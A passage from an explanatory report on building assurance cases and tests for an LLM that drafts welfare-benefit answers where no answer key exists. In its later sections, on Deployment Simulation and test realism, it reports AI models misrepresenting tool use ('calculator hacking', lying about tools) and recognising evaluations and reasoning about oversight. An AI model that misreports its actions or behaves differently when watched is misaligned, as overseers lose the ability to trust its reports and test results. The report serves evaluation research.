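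- A draft tells an ineligible person that they qualify. This falls outside the definition, though the person may later have to repay money, so the agency counts it separately.
- A draft is correct but so confusing that a claimant would probably give up. The agency counts it as serious.
- Experts disagree about a clause, and the draft presents the reading that is worse for the claimant as settled. The agency counts this as serious, whichever reading a court later prefers.

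Under the last rule, experts can grade a draft without agreeing on what the law means, as long as they agree that the point is unsettled.

A limit on serious errors also needs to be paired with a minimum share of questions answered. A system that answered every question with "please ask a caseworker" would make almost no serious errors but would be useless. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes paired limits for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest, and it must not raise more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. The agency might similarly require its system to answer at least 70% of the questions within its scope.

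### The comparator and the tolerable rate

The 95% wildfire limit is absolute, while the cap on false alarms depends on the service that people already have. For the agency, the obvious comparison is with caseworkers writing their own answers. If caseworkers can't keep up, the comparison should also include the claimants who get no answer in time.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without the model caseworkers can answer 8,000 of the month's 10,000 questions, and that serious errors in 2% of those answers harm 160 people. If 5% of the 2,000 people left waiting miss a deadline, another 100 are harmed, for a total of 260. A system that drafted answers to all 10,000 questions with an error rate at the 0.5% limit would harm 50 people even if caseworkers corrected nothing. At a 2% error rate it would harm 200, still fewer than 260.

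On these figures, waiting for a better system would itself harm people. The agency still has reasons to hold the model to a stricter limit than its caseworkers. It doesn't know the caseworkers' true error rate, because there is no answer key for their work either. Caseworkers are also likely to make different mistakes from one another, while a model that misreads a clause may repeat the mistake in every relevant draft. The agency therefore keeps 0.5% as its condition for ordinary release. It uses the comparison to plan for the time before release, for example by paying overtime to clear the queue.

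A comparator can also provide evidence when nobody knows the correct output. Habli and colleagues report on a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes are dangerous. On the same patient cases, the original model recommended a large change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers altered the model's inputs and training to discourage such changes, and the figure fell to 8%. They could measure this improvement without knowing the best dose for each patient.

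The agency could likewise compare the rate of "you don't qualify" answers in the model's drafts with the rate in caseworkers' own answers. A large gap would be a reason to investigate, but a small one would be weak evidence of accuracy, because the model and the caseworkers could be wrong in the same way.

The agency also has to justify the figure of 0.5%. Its reason, again invented, is that its team can trace and correct about 50 wrong answers a month before the claimants permanently lose money. The figure is a maximum, and British safety regulation also expects organisations to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which Feakins and colleagues explain as reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. If the agency could halve the error rate with a day's work on the prompt, it should do so even if it already meets the limit.

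A system can also meet an overall limit while serving one group badly. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 questions come from non-citizens and 10% of those drafts, or 40, contain serious errors. If 10 of the other 9,600 drafts also contain serious errors, the total is 50 and the system just meets the limit, although non-citizens face about a hundred times the error rate of everyone else. The agency therefore adds a second limit of 2% for each of several groups that it lists in advance.

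### Drawing the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an assurance case as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence that by 2014 three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller claims together support a larger one. A circle holds a solution, a reference to evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Solid arrowheads show support, and hollow ones point to context.

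Since version 3, the standard has also let people draw objections. A dashed arrow runs from an objection to its target, which can be a claim, a piece of evidence or the link between them. A cross marks anything that an objection has defeated.

Part of the agency's diagram would look like this in table form:

| Label | Element | Text | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The drafting system is acceptable for the stated use | Top claim |
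| C1 | Context | Statement of use, with version numbers | Context for G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about errors, scope and changes in the law | Supports G1 |
| G2 | Goal | At most 0.5% of drafts contain a serious error | Supports G1 through S1 |
| J1 | Justification | The repair team can correct about 50 answers a month | Explains the figure in G2 |
| G3 | Goal | The system declines questions outside its scope | Supports G1 through S1 |
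| G4 | Goal | The agency will correct past answers when a ruling changes the law | Supports G1 through S1; not yet developed |
| G5 | Goal | The experts who grade drafts read the law correctly | Supports G2 |
| G6 | Goal | The graded drafts resemble those the system will produce in use | Supports G2 |
| G7 | Goal | The experts' grades put the 95% upper bound at or below 0.5% | Supports G2 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Grades for a random sample of drafts | Supports G7 |
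| D1 | Challenge | All the experts learned the law from the same guidance | Challenges G5 |

Because the agency has no answer key, it has to argue for G5, the weakest claim in the diagram, instead of going almost straight from G2 to the test result. Feakins and colleagues complain that some safety cases for advanced AI attach evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. If the agency attached the grades directly to G2, nothing would prompt a reader to ask how the graders knew the right answers.

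SCSC's standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The notation only makes the argument easier to inspect.

### Listing the defeaters

D1 is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. A NASA memorandum defines the term more loosely, as a statement that may cause an audience not to believe a conclusion. The stricter sense is more useful here because an audience can be persuaded to drop a well-founded doubt. The agency needs to search for these possible flaws in the argument as well as for hazards, which are ways the system could hurt somebody.

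Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, work with defeaters in three parts: what is wrong, where in the argument, and why it matters. In that form, D1 would read:

- What: the experts may all misread the definition of "household".
- Where: claim G5.
- Why: they learned it from the same guidance, so a clean sample might show only that the model and the experts share the mistake.

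The agency could answer this challenge by asking a welfare-rights lawyer who has never used the guidance to read the clause independently. If the lawyer agrees with the experts, the agency has some grounds to cross out the challenge, though a court might still disagree with all of them. If the lawyer disagrees, the agency should cross out G5 until it has settled how to grade such drafts. The list should include other defeaters from the start. The first month's questions may come from unusually well-informed claimants, which would make the sample too easy. Graders who know that a model wrote the drafts may mark them more harshly or more kindly than they would a colleague's work.

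Language models can suggest defeaters in bulk, but people still have to decide which ones matter. Rohlinger and colleagues used 171 model-generated defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored the parts of each defeater from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect), ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The lowest figure overstates their disagreement. The experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, but kappa was near zero because they gave so many high scores that chance alone would have produced about as many matches. Even so, one reviewer's judgment is not a reliable way to select defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues also trained software to do the scoring, and it agreed with each expert more than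 the experts agreed with each other. However, it was trained on defeaters on which the experts had agreed, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would score the harder ones.

### Evidence for each claim

Most published arguments of this kind rely on labelled tests at some point. The agency can go through its claims, ask what evidence would normally support each one, and look for a substitute.

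| Claim | Usual evidence | What can stand in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts apply the law correctly | Accuracy against an answer key | Expert grades, plus synthetic cases whose answers follow from the wording of the law | Experts may share a misreading |
| Serious errors stay below 0.5% in use | Outcomes of earlier cases | Expert grades of a random sample from shadow running | Few graded drafts, and the questions may change |
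| Accuracy is similar across groups | Scores by group | The same question in different wording and dialects | Answers can be consistently wrong |
| The search step finds the right clause | Labelled searches | The same test, since an expert can usually mark the relevant clause without settling its meaning | A relevant clause may be missing from the collection |
| The system stays within its scope | Labelled questions | The same test, since the agency wrote the scope itself | Testers may not think of odd questions |
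| Caseworkers catch bad drafts | Trials with known errors | The same test, with errors that the agency plants | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

The last three claims need no substitute for ground truth, because the agency creates or controls the right answers. Only the claims that depend on what the law means lack ground truth, so the agency should spend most of its expert time on those. It can't rely much on evidence from other fields. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that even in medicine most of the evidence comes from benchmarks or simulations, with little from studies in working clinics.

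### Two proposals from York

The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), developed at York, shows what a fuller argument would contain, though such arguments have had little testing. It links four arguments, each written in GSN. The top-level argument is an ethical one, that benefits and risks are distributed fairly among the people affected. This ethical argument depends on an argument about the safety of the whole system, both within its intended conditions and outside them. The safety argument depends in turn on arguments about the models inside the system, with one pattern for models trained for a particular purpose and another for general-purpose models.

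The agency's diagram mainly covers the system and the purpose-specific parts. Under the BIG argument, the agency would also have to ask who would be harmed by the system's errors, which might have led it to notice the non-citizens in the earlier calculation. It would also have to trace each possible harm to a requirement and then to a measurement, so that every test score relates to some harm.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the argument with examples from several fields, including the wildfire detector and the sepsis model. They don't report a complete BIG safety case for a working system, and they call for case studies. The examples show that the parts can be applied separately, but no one has tested whether the whole argument leads to safer decisions.

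Aftab's thesis comes closer to a test. Its method has five phases: cataloguing the ways conversational agents fail, analysing hazards, deriving safety requirements, constructing a safety case in GSN, and evaluating the result. Aftab tried the method on three smaller systems before applying it to Hinata. One checked symptoms, one estimated its own uncertainty, and one advised on insulin doses for diabetes in pregnancy. The insulin system's hazards included giving a wrong dose and failing to give any dose.

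The evaluation combined measurements of the systems' machine-learning models with interviews. People Aftab interviewed about Hinata found the hazards realistic and thought the safety case was useful for governance, trust and communication. Aftab concludes that the method helps find failures that depend on context and makes it easier to trace requirements back to hazards. However, interviews can't establish that the safety case prevented any harm.

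Hinata also differs from the agency's system in that much of its safety case concerns the component that classifies what a patient has said. A tester who hears a patient report eye pain can label the remark correctly on the spot. The agency could reuse Hinata's hazard analysis and layered requirements almost unchanged, but it would still need its own evidence that its system's free-text answers about an uninterpreted law are right.

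### Fixing the decision before the results

The EU's AI Act and the FDA's discussion paper both favour setting thresholds in advance. This matters statistically because a confidence bound is no longer valid if the organisation can keep retesting until it passes. A system whose true error rate is exactly 0.5% has about a one in twenty chance of producing 598 drafts without a serious error. If the agency makes a trivial change to the prompt and draws a fresh sample after each failure, the chance of at least one clean sample in ten attempts is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

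Definitions are just as easy to adjust. Suppose experts find two serious errors in 598 drafts. The upper bound is then just over 1%, and the system fails. Both errors concerned an ambiguous clause, so somebody suggests calling them "interpretive differences". With no errors left, the bound drops to 0.5% and the system passes. The suggestion might be reasonable, but people who have spent months on a project can't judge it fairly once they know it would make the system pass. The agency therefore ruled on disputed clauses beforehand.

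A threshold also needs an action attached to it, or the argument simply moves from whether the system passed to what passing means. The agency might adopt these invented rules, in which "bound" means the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Bound at or below 0.5% overall, and at or below 2% in each listed group | Release: caseworkers use the drafts after an ordinary reading |
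| Overall or group limit missed, but a fresh sample from question types listed in advance meets both | Narrow the use to those types |
| Bound at or below 2% overall and in each listed group, and specialists catch at least three quarters of planted errors | Require a specialist to check every draft against the law |
| Anything else, including unfinished grading | Wait, and carry out the plan for the queue |

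The agency works down the table and takes the first row that fits. The second row requires a fresh sample because anyone can find a subset of questions on which a system happened to do well. The third row is based on the error rate after specialist review. If 2% of drafts contain serious errors and specialists catch three quarters of them, 0.5% of the answers sent still contain one. Because this standard is weaker than the limit on uncorrected drafts, the agency has to adopt it openly and in advance. The calculation also assumes that specialists catch real errors as often as planted ones.

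Under the last row, the agency waits when it has too little evidence as well as when the evidence is bad. A hundred clean drafts leave a bound of about 3%, so the agency would have to wait even though nobody had found anything wrong. If it couldn't grade enough drafts to get a better result, it would be useful to know that before starting.

The rules can change for good reasons, such as a court settling the disputed clause halfway through the grading. The agency should then record the change, its date and the reason, and test the system on new drafts.

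### Nimrod and the critics

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that it left 40% of the risks without proper mitigation, including the fatal one. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the manufacturers. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write the safety case, and few knew it existed.

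The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as excerpted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. An agency could easily make the same assumption about a model that had done well on older benefits.

Nimrod is the standard example used to support two objections to safety cases. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook problems (confirmation bias), and a tidy document can hide weak evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the method against some critics, including the engineer Nancy Leveson, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias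 is credible. They also find very little research on whether safety cases work.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a related criticism. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout development, and that the criticism applies to arguments developers assemble at the end. Their reply is fair in principle, but the Nimrod safety case took years to write and was still bad.

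Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He recommended that they be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the new name. The military kept safety cases, and the MAA's manual on them, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on Nimrod.

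Independent challenge is the usual remedy for confirmation bias, but independence alone wasn't enough for the Nimrod safety case. The defence company QinetiQ was its independent adviser, yet the inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in an extract published by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The agency's challenger therefore needs a specific task and some power. The agency could pay a welfare-rights organisation to find drafts that would harm claimants and add defeaters to the list, and forbid release while any serious defeater remains unanswered. Caseworkers should be able to add defeaters too, since they know which questions claimants ask.

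Explicit defeaters make it harder to leave out an awkward fact, although a team can still fill the list with objections it knows how to answer. Stating confidence deals with weak evidence more directly. GSN allows a small black square on any link, which refers the reader to a separate argument about how far to trust that link. The agency might record high confidence that its sample was random and low confidence that its experts read the household clause correctly. It should keep the two ratings separate, because an average would hide the low one. The risk owner who signs the case would then know that the argument is weakest on the household clause, and could exclude questions about it from the stated use until a court has ruled.

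## Testing on synthetic and borrowed cases

The agency's assurance case so far consists of claims, thresholds and a list of doubts, with hardly any test results. The agency can test the system before claimants send any questions, because its staff can write their own or borrow questions that people asked about something else. Such tests are good at finding errors but much worse at showing how often errors will happen in use.

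### Writing cases from the hazard log

A synthetic case is most useful when it is written to test for a particular hazard. One hazard in the agency's log is deciding eligibility before the claimant has mentioned a second child, so a tester writes a question that leaves out the number of children and checks whether the draft includes a question about it. Another is omitting a deadline, so the tester writes as somebody whose form is due in two days and checks whether the draft mentions the deadline.

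A few such cases can expose a serious fault. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US National Taxpayer Advocate once tested tax programs on four fictitious taxpayers, some of whom qualified for relief after Hurricane Katrina, and several of the programs included no question about it.

The agency can look for hazards that nobody has listed by spreading its test cases over the range of possible questions. Suppose its plan (invented, like all the agency's figures) has ten topics, six kinds of claimant and three levels of difficulty, which makes 180 combinations. The easiest questions depend on one clause, harder ones depend on two clauses that interact, and the hardest leave out a fact or depend on an unclear clause. Adding four languages and three styles of writing brings the total to 2,160, which is a lot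 for a few experts to grade. But with a method that software testers call pairwise testing, 60 well-chosen cases are enough to include every pair, such as every topic with every kind of claimant. This method can miss an error that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a non-citizen writing in Spanish about backdated payments, so the agency should add any such combination that its hazard log suggests.

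Experts then write a definite answer only where the law gives a clear one. If the claimant's income is above a limit stated in the statute, the expert writes "not eligible" and cites the section. If two answers are defensible, the expert records both. If the outcome depends on the unclear household clause, the expert records only that the draft must present the point as unsettled. Two experts should do this separately and withdraw the answer wherever they differ. The cases that keep a definite answer are probably easier for the model too, so its score on them will tend to overstate how well it handles the full set.

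The score also depends on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models chose the right level of urgency 89% of the time on 50 written cases. Half of those cases were emergencies, so sending every patient to hospital would have scored 50%.

The agency doesn't yet know what mix of questions it will receive, and the mix could decide whether the system passes. Suppose the system makes serious errors in 1% of drafts about eligibility, 0.5% of drafts about deadlines and 0.1% of all others. If eligibility makes up 30% of questions, deadlines 20% and other topics 50%, the overall rate is 0.45%, just inside the limit. If eligibility turns out to be 50% and other topics 30%, with deadlines still at 20%, the rate is 0.63%, which is over the limit.

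### A triage test and its replication

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product whose uses include advising people how urgently to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes (short case descriptions) ran in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle to getting care or a misleading remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

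The agency could copy their answer key. Three physicians, working independently from published guidelines, assigned each vignette to one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the rest had two adjacent levels that were both reasonable.

In cases with a single correct triage level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases. But the emergency figure comes from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it did not under-triage in any of 128 responses.

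Sixteen variants of one vignette are good evidence of whether a stray remark changes the answer. In borderline cases, a misleading remark raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3% to 13%, although nearly all of them stayed within the acceptable range. The same variants are weak evidence about emergencies in general, because they all describe one case. For the same reason, the agency can't reach its 598 clean drafts by rewording 40 questions fifteen times each.

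Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the test's format had produced part of the result. The original prompt made the system pick one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. The researchers gave the same 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models, though not to ChatGPT Health, and varied the format. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as patients' messages and allowed free-text replies, and 21% when the models had to reply to the same messages with one letter.

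In every free-text "miss", the model had advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the graders scored as "within 24–48 hours". Many of these replies also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a further check gave a bad result, and a single-letter answer can't include that condition. The answer key was also open to dispute, since a clinician who audited a sample of the results did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

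The replication shows that a tester can change an error rate substantially without changing the cases, though it doesn't clear ChatGPT Health. The agency should test whole draft letters and decide beforehand how to grade one that reads "you don't qualify unless your rent went up in May". The error rate also depends on how much latitude the answer key allows. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of newer models on respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level in 77% of responses. Counting answers that the researchers had marked in advance as acceptable raised this to 89%.

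Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on a case in which a 27-year-old patient reported having thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 variants that described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 that also included normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make such thoughts less dangerous, so we hardly need an answer key to see that one set of responses must be wrong.

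### Metamorphic tests

Comparing related outputs in this way is called metamorphic testing. Software testers developed it for the oracle problem, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes as the difficulty of testing a program whose expected output is unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. A tester who can't say what the output should be may still know how it should change when the input changes. Written as a rule, with f for the system and x₁ and x₂ for two inputs:

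if x₁ and x₂ are related in a stated way, then f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related in a stated way.

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs satisfy a known relation. A program that computes sines, for example, must give the same result for x and x + 2π, whatever that result is. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), and Meta, NASA and Google have since used it. Its main attraction is its low cost, because one relation can check any number of unlabelled inputs.

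The invented benefit is income-tested, and under its rules a higher income never raises the payment. A tester asks about a single parent who earns 1,400 a month and then about the same parent earning 1,500. If the drafts promise 220 and 240, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. Other relations for the agency might be:

| Change to the question | What must hold | Error it could reveal |
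|---|---|---|
| Reword it or translate it | Same verdict, amounts and dates | Dependence on particular words |
| Add an irrelevant detail, such as a pet | Same verdict, amounts and dates | Distraction |
| Change the claimant's name | Same verdict, amounts and dates | Unequal treatment |
| Move the claim from just before the deadline to just after | The draft warns that the claim is late | An ignored deadline |

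Someone who knows the law has to check each relation, because plausible ones can be false. The US Earned Income Tax Credit, for instance, first rises with earnings and later falls, so the agency's income relation would raise false alarms there. A change in the law can also make a correct relation false. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used one under which married people who file separately can't get this credit, and had to change it for 2021, when the rules began letting some of them claim it.

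Their study is close to the agency's problem. Working with legal and tax experts, they drew 16 relations from official tax publications. They used these to test OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax program, on fictitious taxpayers, without having to work out the right tax bill for any of them. In a 15-minute search, the 2020 version failed all of the more than 18,000 tests of the income limit for the Earned Income Tax Credit because it didn't check the limit properly.

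Language models return prose, which is harder to compare than the numbers tax software returns. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) show how much harder this makes testing in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and applied 36 of them to three models, including GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests. The researchers read 967 of these violations and judged 62% to be real faults.

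Many of the false alarms came from the altered inputs. One transformation, meant to add a harmless misspelling, turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from the software that compared the answers, which could miss that two differently worded replies both meant "unknown". The agency can avoid much of this trouble by having the system list its verdict, amounts and dates separately from the letter, and comparing only the lists. It then also has to check that each list matches its letter.

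Even so, people will have to check the alarms. At the rates Cho and colleagues found, 2,500 pairs of drafts would produce 450 alarms, about 170 of them false. Newer models probably violate fewer relations, which would reduce the number of alarms but not necessarily the proportion of false ones. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so running a test once can miss a fault. When Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in more than half.

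### Mistakes that pass

Cho and colleagues chose datasets with answer keys, so they could also count the wrong answers that the relations missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's first answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the first answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong first answers. A model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand the reworded version in the same way.

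In an example from *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025), an American filing as single pays 10% tax on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next band, so someone with $20,000 owes $2,168. A faulty program that charges a flat 12% would calculate $2,400. It would still pass the obvious test that a higher income never means less tax, whatever income levels were tested.

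Their remedy is to compare changes in the output. One of their tests takes two incomes just below a bracket boundary and one above it, and checks that the rate changes when income crosses the boundary. The flat tax fails this test because its rate stays the same. But the tester has to know from the law where the boundary lies, so the test only catches errors in applying rules that are already clear.

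Asking a model the same question many times and checking whether its answers agree has a similar weakness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning (the written working before an answer) switched on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model. The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so agreement between runs is still some evidence that an answer is correct, but the remaining mistakes are harder to catch by repetition.

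An organisation should not choose a model for its consistency either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to known medical mistakes, after allowing for differences in their medical knowledge. Within a single model, however, consistency on a topic didn't predict vulnerability on that topic. Checking a model's answers against another company's model may not catch its errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit by Ding in which confident errors recurred across models from different providers.

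A more specific relation than rewording might help with the agency's unclear household clause. Suppose the law uses one definition of household both for adding up income and for choosing the income limit. A draft that counts a lodger's wages as household income must also count the lodger as a household member when it looks up the limit. Checking for this would catch a model that switches between readings, even though nobody knows which reading a court will prefer. A model that applied the wrong reading throughout would still pass.

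### Deployment Simulation

Invented questions reflect what their writers thought of asking. OpenAI has tried to get around this by reusing real ones. Its method, Deployment Simulation, appears in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which the company released in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with its current model. It removes identifying details and keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message.
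2. The candidate model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. OpenAI fixes a grading prompt for each kind it wants to track, and a model judge counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for the candidate.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

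Williams and colleagues tested the simulation method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They first tested whether it could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's existing approach, a set of difficult prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past. Across nine categories of forbidden content and three releases, the real rate changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremist content, where they had produced no violations from any model and so gave no direction. When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

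OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports fairly good forecasts of actual rates, with a median error of 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories and froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. A much simpler forecast, that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall. Simulation did better mainly where rates had changed a lot, with smaller errors in 8 of 11 such categories. Those categories matter most for a release decision, but nobody can tell beforehand which they will be.

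The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a better guess. To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently, and less from changes in what users asked. This gives the agency a strong reason to run its tests through the actual prompt, search step and document collection.

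Systems that act are harder to simulate. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and letting an unreleased model use live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell a real record from a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 12% of the time. Once the imitating model could see the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and similar material, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The agency's system only searches documents, so the agency can test it on a copy of the collection.

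OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit doesn't matter for an agency concerned about behaviour that occurs in 1 in 200 messages.

### Borrowing from people who asked about something else

Few organisations have millions of their own conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in current traffic.

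On average, the WildChat forecasts were within about threefold of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date. But the range that covers 95% of the forecasts includes errors of up to 11-fold. Six kinds of misbehaviour related to agentic work, such as lying about tools, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

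An agency preparing for a law that hasn't taken effect has no real questions about it to test a model with. The best substitute is probably the questions people send about an older benefit. These questions come from similar people, who make similar spelling mistakes and leave out similar facts. Staff can keep the personal circumstances and change the subject to the new benefit. Questions from the new benefit's first month are better still, though early claimants may not be typical.

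The WildChat result suggests how far to trust a rate measured on borrowed questions. Suppose the agency measures 0.3% on questions about the older benefit. If the true rate for the new benefit could be three times higher or lower, it lies between 0.1% and 0.9%, so the agency still doesn't know whether it meets the 0.5% limit. The factor of three also comes from a different setting. OpenAI could calculate it only because it had private traffic to compare with, which the agency won't have until after release.

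A more basic difference is that OpenAI's graders looked for behaviour that a reader can usually recognise from the conversation or the model's working. The agency could count some errors this way, such as a draft citing a section that doesn't exist or promising a phone call nobody has arranged. But it can't recognise a misread clause this way, so answers to borrowed questions still need expert graders.

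### Whether the tests resemble real use

Writing hundreds of cases by hand is slow. A model can write them faster, but it may produce questions that suit it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models create translation tests and grade the results. Each model ranked itself first. The bias came partly from the grading and partly from the test texts, because each model's stylistic habits made its texts uniform even when the instructions asked for variety. More varied source texts reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

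*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on software that ranks job applicants, recommends generating cases with one family of models and scoring them with another. The agency could similarly have a different company's model write its cases, though two companies' models may share blind spots. Ideally, people would write at least a quarter of the cases. If the system does clearly worse on these than on model-written cases of equal difficulty, the agency should give less weight to its score on the model-written ones.

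Model-written inputs are also too tidy. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), models wrote longer search queries than people did, and tests built on synthetic data often overestimated search systems that used language models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that models standing in for survey respondents gave more coherent answers than real people, across a narrower range. An agency that used only such inputs would rarely test its model on a letter in which the claimant contradicts herself.

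Experts also write tidy cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the triage vignettes gave exact durations and the number of inhaler uses, with a precision "no patient produces". Rewriting cases to sound more natural can alter the facts. A physician checked 60 model-written rewrites against the originals and found that eight had changed the urgency or the content, so the researchers replaced them. If the agency rewrites old questions, somebody should check that the facts haven't changed. Some cases should leave out a fact that matters, with a scripted reply ready in case the draft includes a question about it.

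Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. The model's working also contained reasoning about how someone might be overseeing it in 62% of records from evaluations of scheming and 76% of records from evaluations of cheating on tasks, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

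A model may be able to recognise a test without behaving better in it. Recognition may matter little for the agency's central worry, since a model that misunderstands a clause will do so whether or not it suspects a test. It is more likely to affect results that depend on care, such as whether a draft requests a missing fact or states that a point is unsettled. The agency can check how recognisable its cases are by mixing them with real questions from the first month and asking a model to pick out the invented ones. If the model does much better than chance, the agency should improve the cases and, until it does, give less weight to results about the system's caution.

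## Checking a sample with experts

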